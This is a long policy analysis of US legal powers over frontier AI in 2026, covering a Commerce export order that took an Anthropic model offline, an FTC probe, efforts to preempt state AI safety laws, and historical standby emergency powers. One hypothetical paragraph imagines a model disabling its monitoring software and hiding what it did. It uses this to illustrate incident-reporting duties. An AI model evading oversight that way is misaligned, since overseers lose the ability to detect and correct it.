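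The complaint argued that the order exceeded the export control act, as MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports, and that Fable's answers are informational materials. Congress exempted decisions under the 2018 act from the statute that people normally use to challenge federal agencies, so Legion would have had to show that Commerce had clearly exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. That is harder than showing that an agency explained its decision badly.

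No judge ruled on the dispute. Spencer Fane, the firm that represented Legion, reports in *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) that Legion dropped the case after access returned. Shutzer, a lawyer at the firm, said the case had been about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process."

The dismissal leaves Commerce free to make the same claim again. If a court had ruled against it, officials would have lost the tool for every future emergency, as happened with tariffs. The next company to receive such a letter will also have reason to settle, because a lawsuit can take months, during which the company earns nothing from its newest model and its competitors release theirs. Officials can get much of what they want from a legally doubtful power, at least from companies with a lot to lose.

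### What the letter could and could not do

The June order supports the view that the government gives up little by declining to regulate. The administration had revoked Biden's reporting order, stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule and declined to create a licensing system. It still got a frontier model off the market on a Friday evening by sending a letter to one company, without a new statute, public comments or a court order.

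The government's letter ordered Anthropic to cut off foreigners, and the models went offline for everyone only because the company could not sort its users by nationality. A developer that checked passports could have kept serving Americans, and companies that now expect such letters have a reason to build those checks. Export law also wouldn't obviously let officials stop a company from training a model, or from using it inside the United States with American staff. A licence requirement for exports would do little if a model were dangerous because its developer could not control it, rather than because foreigners might misuse it.

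The letter also did not set a uniform rule. Rozenshtein reported that the government had no plans to impose similar controls on other models with comparable cyber abilities. OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 that month because officials asked it to, so two leading developers faced different demands under different procedures. The House members asked whether the danger was unique to one company's model, whether Commerce had measured every model against the same standard, and what a developer would have to do to get a restriction lifted. Nobody outside the government could answer those questions from the letter. A company considering a voluntary pause would want all of those answers, because it would be trusting officials to hold its rivals back too.

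Commerce could have made the control general, because Section 744.22 lets BIS impose the same requirement through a notice in the *Federal Register*, the government's official journal, instead of a private letter. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could also publish technical thresholds in a holding category of the control list, so that every developer would know when a model would trigger a control. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that Commerce has regularly used private letters to restrict chip sales to China, often as a first step towards public restrictions. However, a general control would have the same weakness over remote access, and more companies could afford to challenge it.

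The same article argues that Commerce may be able to use only private, one-off orders unless the government is willing to consider broader AI safety rules. That overstates the case a little, because the regulations also provide public routes, but it describes the administration's position well. An agency with a published standard for dangerous cyber abilities could have told Anthropic on 12 June which test Fable 5 had failed and given OpenAI the same test.

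A second Just Security article, *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*, partly blames the events of June on the revocation of Biden's reporting order. The missing reports probably made little difference in this case. Government testers had worked on Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, and officials learned of the weakness within days of the launch. But they had no agreed way to judge how serious it was, and Biden's order would not have given them one.

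### The objection that nobody should have this power

Some critics think the episode shows the danger of giving any government the power to shut down AI models. Adam Thierer, a policy analyst at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the order a significant escalation in the politicisation of AI and in the "centralization of control over advanced computation". He also held Anthropic partly responsible, because it had spent years asking Washington for controls on frontier models. Two days before the letter, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published an essay arguing that the government should be able to block a dangerous model.

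The critics have evidence that this administration would abuse such a power. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to let the military use Claude for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export order. In late August a federal judge, Rita Lin, ruled that the Pentagon had acted illegally by punishing the company for its criticism (Michigan Public, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*, 2026). Her ruling covered the Pentagon's label and did not directly address Commerce's motives. But the same administration restricted the same company four months after the label, in secret and without a standard, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether the order was a safety measure or a reprisal.

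The order also hurt allied governments that had nothing to do with the dispute and had been using Mythos to look for weaknesses in their own critical systems. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, said that a country dependent on others for its technology "can be unplugged overnight." If allies respond by building their own models or buying them elsewhere, the United States will have less influence over frontier AI in the next emergency. Anthropic warned that holding every developer to the standard apparently applied to Fable 5 would essentially halt all new releases.

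These are good reasons to distrust the power, but they don't show that a government without an AI statute lacks it. Commerce found something close to a shutdown power in a general law, and it or another agency may do so again. To prevent that, opponents would need Congress to limit the export control act, and some of them would then have to say what should happen when a model really is dangerous. Amodei, Anthropic and Rozenshtein all want Congress to write a specific power with standards and a defined process, and several members have since proposed one.

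A clear statute might lead presidents to stop models more often, which weakens the case for passing one. Officials who doubt that an order is legal can be cautious about using it widely or for long, because they might lose in court. A statute would remove that doubt. Whether it would restrain presidents more than legal uncertainty does depends on how strict its conditions are and how quickly a judge could review an order.

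### The Federal Trade Commission's investigation

Officials have used both export control and consumer protection law, which are general laws, against AI companies. The FTC opened an investigation in the summer of 2026 and confirmed in mid-October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). It reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

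The FTC relies on its long-standing power over unfair and deceptive practices. A company deceives consumers if, for example, it makes a misleading claim about its product's safety. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial harm that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. Neither test mentions AI, but because they don't depend on the customer's nationality or on an awkward definition of "export", the FTC can consider harm to Americans, which Lutnick's letter did not address.

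The FTC can compel companies to hand over documents and answer questions, and judges usually enforce reasonable demands. This lets the government learn about incidents that companies would rather keep private, even without the reporting order that Trump revoked. The September accord on superintelligence creates no legal duties, but a company that told its customers it was following the accord when it wasn't might be deceiving them.

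If the commission thinks a company is breaking the law, it can ask a federal judge to stop the practice while the case proceeds. It more often negotiates a settlement, which typically binds the company for twenty years and exposes it to fines if it breaks the terms. A settlement can restrict the use of a technology, as in 2023, when the pharmacy chain Rite Aid agreed that for five years it would not use facial recognition for surveillance in its shops. Anthropic has said the current investigation could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models.

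But the FTC cannot require a company to get approval before it releases a model or order an industry to pause. A settlement binds only the company that signs it. To bind every company, the commission would have to write a rule under a 1975 law that adds steps to the usual notice and comment, and such rules have often taken years. It must also tie each demand to consumer harm, a requirement that suits a leak of private data but is a poor fit for a model that might help a foreign army.

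Unlike the export order, the investigation could still produce a public account of what a company did wrong. If the FTC sues, it will have to give that account and prove it to a judge, and other developers could learn from the complaint what the commission considers unsafe.

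## State AI laws: blocking them without a federal standard

In 2026, federal officials used general statutes against AI companies, but they have had less success against state AI laws. The Trump administration and its allies have tried to block these laws through Congress, two agencies and the courts. By December 2026 they had not overridden any, although one lawsuit led Colorado to agree to suspend enforcement of its AI act. California, New York and Illinois had by then passed safety laws for the largest developers. If Congress blocked those laws without writing a federal one, these companies would face almost no binding federal or state safety rules written for them.

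### The moratorium that the Senate removed

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states and cities from enforcing almost any law on AI for ten years. The ban's sponsors put it in a budget bill because the Senate can pass one with a simple majority, while most other bills need 60 votes to end debate.

Bullock (2025), in *AI Federalism*, describes how supporters narrowed the proposal in the Senate. They renamed it a "temporary pause", cut it to five years, exempted laws that apply to all technologies alike, and made it a condition of new federal broadband money. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Opposition was weaker than this margin suggests, because Senator Ted Cruz, the proposal's main supporter there, voted for removal after a compromise with a Republican colleague fell through. In November, Republicans tried to add preemption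 to the annual defence bill, but Congress passed the bill without it.

If the House version of the 2025 budget bill had become law, no state could have enforced an AI safety law until 2035. Trump had already revoked Biden's executive order requiring some AI developers to report to the federal government.

### The FCC chairman's case for federal power

The White House also looked for an agency that could preempt state laws without an act of Congress. Its July 2025 AI Action Plan proposed that the FCC examine whether state AI rules interfere with the agency's work under the Communications Act.

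FCC chairman Brendan Carr thought section 253 of the Communications Act gave the agency a legal basis for blocking state AI laws. That section bars state laws that "prohibit or have the effect of prohibiting" a company from offering a telecommunications service, and it lets the FCC preempt them. Broadband Breakfast's *Trump AI Plan Spurs FCC Review of State Regulations* reports Carr's view that the FCC can step in if a state or local law prevents companies from deploying "modern infrastructure". On 30 September 2025 the agency opened an inquiry that asked whether state AI laws have this effect on wired networks, and whether it should strike down such laws without waiting for a company to complain. In a parallel proposal on wireless networks, it invited the public to "provide legal theories" for its authority over state AI rules, according to HWG's *AI & Emerging Technologies Alert* (2025).

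Carr's argument is most convincing for laws that directly affect telephone companies. These companies use AI to run their networks, and a state could in theory restrict that use so tightly that a company could no longer offer service. Section 253 might then apply, as it does when a city makes it impossible to lay cable. But a law that requires an AI developer to publish its safety plans does not stop anyone from offering telephone service.

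*Can the FCC Preempt State Laws on AI?*, by the advocacy group Public Knowledge, which supported federal net neutrality rules, argues that the FCC cannot preempt these laws. Section 253 protects telecommunications services, and AI is not one. Since the Sixth Circuit's 2025 ruling, broadband is not one either. The FCC also has ancillary authority, but when it tried to require copy protection in television sets, a federal appeals court held that this authority does not extend to what happens before or after a transmission. A chatbot composes its answer before the network carries it, so the same limit would probably apply.

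Under *Mozilla v. FCC*, an agency with no power to regulate an industry cannot preempt state rules for it. Route Fifty's *FCC chair floats preempting state AI laws* (2025) cites the Congressional Research Service for much the same point. State attorneys general also objected, in comments published by the California Attorney General, that an FCC with power over every use of AI would have power over much of ordinary life, because AI recommends films, ranks products, helps diagnose illness and processes court filings.

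Carr told senators in December 2025 that he would be "open-minded" about taking the matter further, according to FedScoop's *Brendan Carr says FCC will be ‘open-minded’ on Trump order* (2025). A year later the FCC had not overridden any state AI law. To replace state disclosure rules with its own, the FCC would have to claim the power to regulate AI developers, which a later commission could use to write much stricter rules.

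### The December 2025 order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. It gave several agencies tasks:

- The attorney general had to form an AI Litigation Task Force, whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department had to publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws, and states with such laws would lose access to part of the federal broadband money.
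- The FCC had to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard that would override conflicting state laws.
- The FTC had to explain when its ban on deceptive practices preempts state laws that make AI models alter "truthful outputs".

The order could not preempt state laws by itself, and Alan Butler, who runs EPIC, wrote that the president has no authority to "eliminate" them. Its effect therefore depended on which legal arguments judges would accept. One argument it suggested, that some state AI laws unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce, already looks weak. Public Knowledge points out that the Supreme Court has let California ban the sale of pork from cruelly confined pigs, including pigs raised in other states.

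The FTC's statement and Commerce's list were both due on 11 March 2026, but neither had appeared more than a month later, according to Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026). On 20 March the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard", which amounted to admitting that the order was not enough. Congress had not passed one by early December, and Democrats take control of the House in January.

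The administration has had some success through persuasion. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, introduced a bill that would have required AI companies to publish safety protocols, report incidents and protect whistleblowers. The White House called the bill unfixable, and Fiefia withdrew it. No court was involved, and Fiefia can reintroduce the bill and plans to do so in the coming session.

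### The FTC and "truthful outputs"

The FTC's argument starts from Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans deceptive practices. If a state required a company to change a model's accurate answers so that they treat different groups more equally, the company would be giving customers inaccurate answers while presenting them as accurate. It could not obey the state without deceiving its customers, so the state law would conflict with the federal one.

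On 1 July 2026 the commission voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a policy statement along these lines, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Under the proposal, a law like Colorado's AI Act would be "impliedly preempted" to the extent it conflicts with federal regulation. Colorado had already repealed that act before the vote (Sequeira, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, 2026). The statement was still a proposal in late November.

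Andy Jung, a lawyer at the think tank TechFreedom, explained months earlier in *The FTC’s AI Preemption Authority is Limited* (2026) why the argument would probably fail. He notes that Section 5 has no clause preempting state law. It also leaves plenty of room for state law, since every state has its own consumer protection statute and the FTC often works with the states to enforce them. Section 5 could therefore preempt a state law only if the two directly conflicted. But judges presume that Congress did not mean to displace state law unless it clearly said so, and Congress deliberately wrote Section 5 in general terms.

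Jung argues that the FTC would need a specific rule, written under its slow 1975 procedure, to create a clear conflict with state law. The commission would have to publish two rounds of notices, analyse the costs and benefits, probably hold hearings, and show that the deception is widespread. It would also have to find a state law that requires deception. Colorado could have answered that its act made models more accurate by stopping them from repeating the biases in old hiring and lending decisions. Jung adds that Section 5 covers business practices, so it would not apply to a model's opinion on a political question.

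Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026) compares the proposal with the FTC's 1978 plan to limit television advertising of sugary food to children, after which Congress cut back the agency's powers. Even if judges accepted the FTC's theory, it would apply mainly to laws against bias. A company that reports a dangerous incident to a state office isn't deceiving anyone, so the FTC has no obvious way to use the theory to block the safety laws for large developers.

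### The Justice Department joins xAI's lawsuit

Colorado's 2024 act required companies to take reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination" in areas such as hiring and lending. On 9 April 2026, before the act took effect, Elon Musk's company xAI asked a federal court to block it. The Justice Department joined the case on 24 April. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* calls this the administration's first move in court against a state AI law.

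The department argued that the Colorado act violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, not that federal law preempted it. A 1964 civil rights statute gave the department the right to join such a case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*, the government argued that the act would push companies to adjust their systems to even out results between demographic groups, and that doing so is itself a form of discrimination. The act also exempted discrimination meant to increase diversity. In Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026), a senior department official says that such laws force companies to "infect" their products with ideology.

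Three days later, at the request of both sides, the judge ordered Colorado not to enforce the act until two weeks after a ruling on xAI's request for an injunction. xAI doesn't have to file that request until the state finishes writing the rules that carry out the law. In May, Colorado replaced the act with a narrower law on transparency and consumer rights, which takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless the lawsuit delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). The judge's order also covers the new law. By mid-November the court had not ruled on any substantive issue.

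The lawsuit may have hurried Colorado's legislators, but they had already postponed the act once, and well before xAI sued, people expected them to amend it again. The case therefore gives little evidence that the federal government can win such a dispute. But it shows that a state may agree not to enforce a law while a lawsuit is pending, so the federal government can keep a law out of use for months without proving its case.

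The department also supported xAI's challenge to a Minnesota ban on tools that create fake nude images of real people (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). In September the judge refused to block the ban, mainly because xAI had waited nearly three months to sue. The judge did not discuss whether the law was constitutional. xAI has appealed, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*.

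Neither case concerns the safety laws for large developers. The equal protection argument would not work against a law that requires incident reports, because such a law has nothing to do with race or sex. The First Amendment is a more serious threat, because the safety laws work mostly by requiring disclosure. Executive Order 14365 also directed Commerce to look for state laws that unconstitutionally force companies to disclose information, according to Ropes & Gray's *Examining the Landscape and Limitations of the Federal Push* (2026).

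### The laws that now apply to large developers

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its strictest duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in Biden's revoked executive order. They must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, and they must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. The law also protects employees who report dangers.

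New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), the law applies the same revenue threshold and also requires companies to publish frameworks, but gives them only 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. The maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, at most 0.2 percent of the annual revenue of any company the law covers, so the fine matters less than the publicity.

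Illinois's SB 315, a similar law, takes effect on the same day. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, beginning in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

Suppose that on the morning of Monday 1 March 2027, engineers at a large developer discover that one of their models has switched off the software that monitors it and hidden what it did. Nobody is in immediate danger, but the incident counts as critical in both California and New York. The company must report it to New York by Thursday morning and to California by Tuesday 16 March, twelve days later. Under Illinois law, an independent auditor will also examine the company the following year, which makes the incident harder to conceal.

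In practice, the company would probably write one report and send it to every state by Thursday. The different deadlines would add little burden, and companies are used to meeting the strictest of several deadlines when hackers steal customers' data.

The state laws are less useful for responding to a fault once it has been reported. If other companies' models might have the same fault, someone needs to warn those companies and perhaps require them to check. California and New York can punish a developer for failing to report, but their laws do not let officials order every developer to stop using a type of model. California may pass the report on to the federal government, but the company has no duty to send it to any federal official. A federal official who received it would need some other legal basis to act on it.

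### Can Congress block state rules and write its own later?

Supporters of preemption without a federal replacement have a respectable precedent in the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978. The act ended most federal control over fares and routes and barred states from regulating airlines' "rates, routes, or services". If states had been free to step in, an airline flying between Texas and California might have faced two sets of price controls. Inflation-adjusted fares fell for decades afterwards. Congress could still legislate later, and in 2024 it passed a law on refunds for cancelled flights. On this view, Congress can likewise block state AI laws now without setting a federal standard, then legislate once it knows more.

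Supporters of preemption can add that state rules are also hard to undo. Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law & AI, criticises the moratorium but accepts that regulating a new technology too early can lock a country into bad rules, which is an argument for preempting early. Companies also adapt to whatever rules come first. At a debate on 1 December 2026, Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade association, described conflicting laws. Some online safety laws require companies to check users' ages, while others restrict the personal information needed to do so. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that he warned smaller companies might leave states where compliance becomes too difficult.

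Schruers has a good point about conflicting laws, but his examples mostly concern consumer products. The three safety laws impose similar requirements and cover only large developers. California's law also lets the state's emergency services office accept compliance with an equivalent federal reporting rule. A federal standard could therefore replace California's reporting duty without a dispute over preemption, but the federal government would first have to write one.

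Bullock argues that the airline precedent is much narrower than the moratorium. By 1978, federal and state governments had regulated airlines for decades, and Congress knew what it was giving up. The airline law also left most state aviation law in place, including rules on airport zoning, pilots' licences and lost luggage. The moratorium would have covered any state law "regulating artificial intelligence models", with a few exceptions, only a few years after the technology became widespread. Where Congress has preempted state law that broadly, as with medical devices, it has set up a detailed federal system instead.

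More important for emergencies, the airline law deregulated fares but left federal power over safety and airspace in place. The Federal Aviation Administration used that power on 11 September 2001 to order every civilian aircraft in American airspace to land. Congress has given no agency comparable authority over frontier models. The airline case is therefore good evidence that Congress can safely block state economic rules when a federal agency can still act on safety, but weak evidence for blocking state safety rules when no agency can.

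Courts can also expand a narrow bar on state laws. In 1992 the Supreme Court held that the Airline Deregulation Act prevented state attorneys general from using their consumer protection laws against misleading fare advertisements, because the advertisements related to rates. A bar on state laws "regulating artificial intelligence" would be much broader from the start.

Bullock uses the history of electricity to show why nobody could have drawn the right boundary between federal and state authority at the start. When American homes began using electric power in the 1880s, generators had to be within a few miles of their customers, and cities regulated the industry. States began taking over in 1907. Once power could travel long distances, courts struck down state rules on sales across state lines, and in 1935 Congress gave a federal agency control of those sales and left local ones to the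 states. If Congress had barred all state rules on electricity in the 1890s, it would have had to license electricians itself or leave them unlicensed. Bullock finds the same pattern in railways, nuclear power and telecommunications, and concludes that Congress should preempt narrow kinds of state law once it has decided on a federal policy.

Critics also argue that state laws produce experience a federal law could draw on. Fiefia called the states "laboratories of democracy" at the December debate, and Butler argued that Congress should find the strongest state protections and match them. There is little such experience so far. By December 2026 California's law had been in force for eleven months, and New York's and Illinois's had not taken effect. From 2027 California's emergency services office must publish an annual anonymised summary of the incident reports it receives, which may be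 the first systematic public record of safety failures at frontier developers. A federal bar on state laws would end that record just as it began, and federal officials could not later recreate it for the missing years.

Bullock thinks frontier development is mostly an interstate matter that the federal government would ideally regulate, and he would accept preemption of state whistleblower and transparency laws if Congress enacted federal versions of them. Several of the 2026 bills offer a trade like this. One would block certain state laws for three years, and Fiefia objected that "three years is a lifetime in AI". The ban on taxing internet access also began as a three-year measure and was later made permanent.

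The trade also affects whether Congress legislates at all. Companies want relief from state laws, and some members of Congress want federal safety rules. Because an ordinary bill needs 60 votes in the Senate, each side has something to offer the other. In November 2025, Bullock thought a new moratorium would probably have to come with real federal policy, since Republicans would need seven Democratic votes. If Congress first barred state laws for ten years, companies would have much less reason to support a federal standard, because the members who want one would have little left to offer in return.

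## How fast governments act with and without standby powers

In every case so far, people who think regulatory restraint does little lasting harm answer that Congress can create whatever power officials need once a crisis comes. This assumes something like what Vermeule (2008) calls a "rational legislature", one that updates its view of a risk as evidence arrives and gives the executive new power to match. The alternative is a standby power, which a legislature enacts in advance for use only after a stated trigger occurs. Its value depends on how long Congress would otherwise take to act.

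### Laws that Congress passed in weeks

Congress authorised military force within a week of the attacks of 11 September 2001. The USA PATRIOT Act, which expanded the government's surveillance powers, passed the Senate with one vote against and became law 45 days after the attacks.

In 2008 Congress moved even faster. Lehman Brothers failed on 15 September. Posner and Vermeule recount in *Crisis Governance in the Administrative State* that four days later Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson asked Congress for authority to spend $700 billion on mortgage-related assets. The House rejected a revised bill on 29 September by 228 votes to 205, and the Dow Jones index fell 778 points. The Senate passed another version on 1 October. On 3 October, 18 days after Lehman failed, the House accepted it and President George W. Bush signed it.

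In both cases the administration sent Congress a draft of the law it wanted, so members didn't have to start from nothing. Parts of the PATRIOT Act had been proposed before the attacks. In HNN's *The Patriot Act Wasn't Given Real Scrutiny* (2005), a New York Law School professor recalls that many observers saw it as a collection of extreme proposals that had failed before. The professor meant this as a criticism, but the reuse of old proposals also helps explain why the act passed so quickly.

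Both laws were also quick to write because they mostly gave officials powers or money and let them decide how to use them. The rescue law was so broad that within eleven days Treasury changed its plan from buying mortgage assets to buying shares in banks. It later used the same money to rescue carmakers, although Congress had failed to pass a separate bill for them.

Critics say Congress knew too little about what it was passing. According to Sunlight Foundation's *Congress Had No Time to Read the USA PATRIOT Act* (2009), members barely had access to the final text before they voted, and the public had none. The Senate had limited debate on its version to four hours. In 2008, economists and members of Congress called Paulson's draft of the rescue law a "blank check" and accused him of rushing Congress when it should have held hearings. Senate leaders also added about $150 billion in tax breaks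 to the final law to win votes, and many of these were unrelated to the crisis.

Observers disagree about how much Congress changed the PATRIOT Act. *The USA Patriot Act*, from the Association of College & Research Libraries, describes the final law as only modestly different from the attorney general's proposal. Posner and Vermeule think Congress pushed back substantially and the administration got most, but not all, of what it wanted. They accept that the executive still ended up with large new powers, which they consider practically inevitable because legislators who know little and face a frightened public can only "hand the reins to the executive and hope for the best."

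Congress can act within weeks if officials ask for broad discretion and the public is afraid. This supports the case for restraint, but many people who favour restraint also distrust government control of AI, and a law passed this way would probably have fewer limits than one written in a calm year. *The Contingent Origins of Financial Legislation* (2021) disputes the claim that financial laws are mostly hasty reactions to crises. It argues that they follow many kinds of events, after one determined advocate has assembled a temporary coalition. If AI law works the same way, Congress could legislate before a disaster, but nobody can say when such a coalition would form.

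### What officials did before Congress acted

Officials responded to the 2001 attacks and the 2008 financial crisis without waiting for Congress. The Federal Aviation Administration grounded civilian aircraft on the day of the attacks. In 2008 the Federal Reserve lent to AIG under a 1932 statute. Its rescue of Bear Stearns that March had been its first lending under the statute since the 1930s. The Treasury guaranteed money market funds, where many people and companies keep cash, with a fund Congress had created in 1934 to stabilise the dollar. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation used an emergency clause to guarantee new bank debt, taking on a possible liability of more than $1 trillion.

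Some of these powers were effectively standby powers. The 1932 statute imposed almost no burden while unused, and in September 2008 it let the Federal Reserve act in a day. Officials improvised other uses. The New Rambler's *Review of TO THE EDGE* quotes the political scientist Philip Wallach, who found that officials "cobbled together authorities where they could find them". Paul Volcker, a former Federal Reserve chairman, said that the rescue of Bear Stearns in March 2008 had gone to "the very edge of its lawful and implied powers", according to Law & Liberty's *The Adhoc-racy and the Rule of Law in the 2008 Financial Crisis*.

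Improvising was easier in finance than it would be in AI, because the Federal Reserve could attach conditions to loans that failing companies badly wanted. Officials trying to stop an AI developer may have nothing to offer that the developer wants.

### Twenty-two months to a reform law

The rescue law of October 2008 did not regulate derivatives or require banks to hold more capital. Congress did both in the Dodd-Frank Act, which President Obama signed on 21 July 2010, 22 months after Lehman failed. His administration had published its proposals in June 2009. The House passed a bill that December, and the Senate passed its own the following May.

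Even then, most of the act's requirements did not bind anyone until agencies had written rules. Mandatory clearing of swaps began in March 2013, but the CFTC did not adopt its capital rule for swap dealers that bank regulators don't supervise until July 2020, almost twelve years after AIG's near-failure showed why such a rule might matter.

Dodd-Frank took longer because it imposed lasting costs on companies that could lobby against every clause, whereas the rescue law mostly gave companies money. Congress also had to settle details in Dodd-Frank, such as which contracts needed clearing and which agency was responsible for which dealers, whereas the rescue law left such details to Treasury.

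An AI law could resemble either of them. Congress might pass a short statute in a few weeks that let an official order every developer to stop using a type of model. A uniform safety standard with tests, thresholds and exemptions would be closer to Dodd-Frank. Some crises lead to neither kind of law, as has been the case so far with the collapse of FTX.

### The AI warnings of September 2026

In September 2026, Congress faced a partial test of how fast it could act on AI. Early that month, after the summer's break-ins by AI models, several current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI warned publicly that their companies' products could threaten human survival. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, wrote to congressional leaders that the hacking incidents had "removed lingering doubts" about what AI agents could do, and asked for a vote on their bill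 to test advanced models.

A push in Congress for an AI safety bill stalled within three weeks. On 10 September, Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, reported that senators from both parties might introduce a bill within days. By 16 September the chance of passing anything before the November elections was "essentially shut", according to Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress' AI safety window is closing*. On 29 September the same reporters described the Senate talks as at a standstill. Senator Ted Cruz, who chaired the committee responsible, said that the two parties had not agreed on a bill and that he was frustrated. The companies signed their voluntary accord at the White House the same day.

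*AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) describes obstacles to legislation, including the Senate's 60-vote threshold and a six-week House recess that was about to begin. It also gives the best reason for optimism, which is that the two parties now cooperate most often during crises. After the pandemic and the January 2021 attack on the Capitol, Congress passed large bipartisan laws on infrastructure, semiconductors and gun safety.

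The bigger difference from 2001 and 2008 was that the president did not want a law. Trump called the warnings a "hoax". Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson said companies "can self-regulate" and could slow down if they wanted to. Trump also wrote that the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies. He was partly right, as Anthropic had found in June, but the government had not used any of those powers to make a rule that applied to every developer.

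Three months after the warnings, Congress had passed no AI safety law. In November, senators were still debating how to proceed, and one proposed a special committee on AI (Associated Press, *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*, 2026). Democrats plan to introduce many AI bills when they take control of Congress in January (Claims Journal, *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress*, 2026). Trump can veto an AI safety bill until January 2029, and overriding him would take a two-thirds vote in both houses.

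This is only weak evidence about how Congress would respond to a disaster. The hacked systems were quickly recovered and nobody had died, so members could reasonably think they had time. It is better evidence about how Congress responds to warnings. If Congress needs visible harm before it acts, acting quickly afterwards does not help the people already harmed.

A standby power would probably not have changed much that September either, since a president who thinks a danger is a hoax won't use a power to deal with it. But a later president could have used it without asking Congress first.

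### The price controls that Nixon did not want

The Economic Stabilization Act is the clearest example of a power that was ready when a president wanted it, though also a cautionary one. In August 1970, with inflation rising, Congress gave President Nixon authority to "issue such orders as he may deem appropriate" to control prices, rents, wages and salaries. The Act was part of a bill extending the Defense Production Act, which President Biden later used to demand reports from AI developers.

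In *Statement on Signing Bill Extending the Defense Production Act*, Nixon (1970) said he would have rejected the bill if the Defense Production Act had not been about to expire. He had already told Congress that he did not intend to use the controls the bill authorized, which he thought suitable only for an extreme emergency such as all-out war, and that if members wanted controls, they should make them mandatory. The House had just rejected a mandatory freeze 270 to 11. Time magazine later described the new law as part of a "cat-and-mouse game", and the law let members blame Nixon for inflation without voting for controls themselves.

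A year later, on the evening of 15 August 1971, Nixon announced a 90-day freeze on wages, prices and rents, the first in peacetime according to *President Nixon's Wage and Price Controls* (Martorelli, 2021). The official in charge had no staff for the job, so he borrowed 360 tax offices and 2,019 farm agency offices to answer the public's questions. Within two days, the carmakers withdrew price increases they had announced for their 1972 models. The freeze had already made the increases illegal, but Nixon praised the companies' "voluntary cooperation" in his *Statement About Rescission of Price Increases by Automobile Manufacturers* (Nixon, 1971).

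A meat workers' union sued in September, arguing that Congress could not give a president so much power. A federal court upheld the act in October, while the freeze was still in effect. Because the act was already law, opponents could challenge the controls only after they began.

The Economic Stabilization Act of 1970 let Nixon impose wage and price controls very quickly. But its only trigger was his own judgement, so he was able to use it in conditions far short of the emergency he had described. Polls showed strong public support at first. Congress extended the act twice and let it expire in 1974 (Murphy, 1986, *Economic Stabilization Act 84 Stat. 799 (1970)*). By then inflation was above 10 percent. Rising oil and food prices caused much of that, but most economists think the controls also created shortages and only delayed price increases.

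So a president's promise not to use a power gives very little protection, even while that president is in office. People who fear that a future administration would misuse a standby power over AI can point to this case. Conditions written into the statute would protect them better than a promise.

### Gasoline rationing that never began

Congress was far more careful with gasoline rationing. The Energy Policy and Conservation Act of 1975 required the executive branch to submit a standby rationing plan, and President Carter sent his to Congress in March 1979. Carter (1979) explained in *Standby Gasoline Rationing Plan Statement on Senate Approval of the Plan* that the plan was meant only to distribute fuel in an orderly way during a serious shortage. Under the act, the plan would lapse unless both houses approved it by a deadline.

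The Senate approved the standby gasoline rationing plan by 58 votes to 39 on 8 May 1979. Two days later, the House rejected it by 159 votes to 246, according to Voteview's *96th Congress > House > Vote 128* (1979). The revolution in Iran had cut oil exports and drivers in California were already queuing for fuel, so the vote came at about the time when people could most easily imagine needing the plan. A standby power that requires a fresh vote in Congress can fail for the same reasons as an ordinary bill.

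In November 1979 Congress changed the procedure so that a new gasoline rationing plan would take effect unless Congress disapproved it. Representative Richard Ottinger wanted to allow rationing after a 15 percent shortage had lasted 30 days, warning that a higher threshold would leave the president powerless until the situation was "truly catastrophic", according to LCV's *Gasoline Rationing* (1979). The threshold stayed at 20 percent. At one point the House also voted to give Congress two chances to reject any plan, once when the president drafted it and again when he tried to use it (The Michigan Daily's *Rationing bill collapses in House*).

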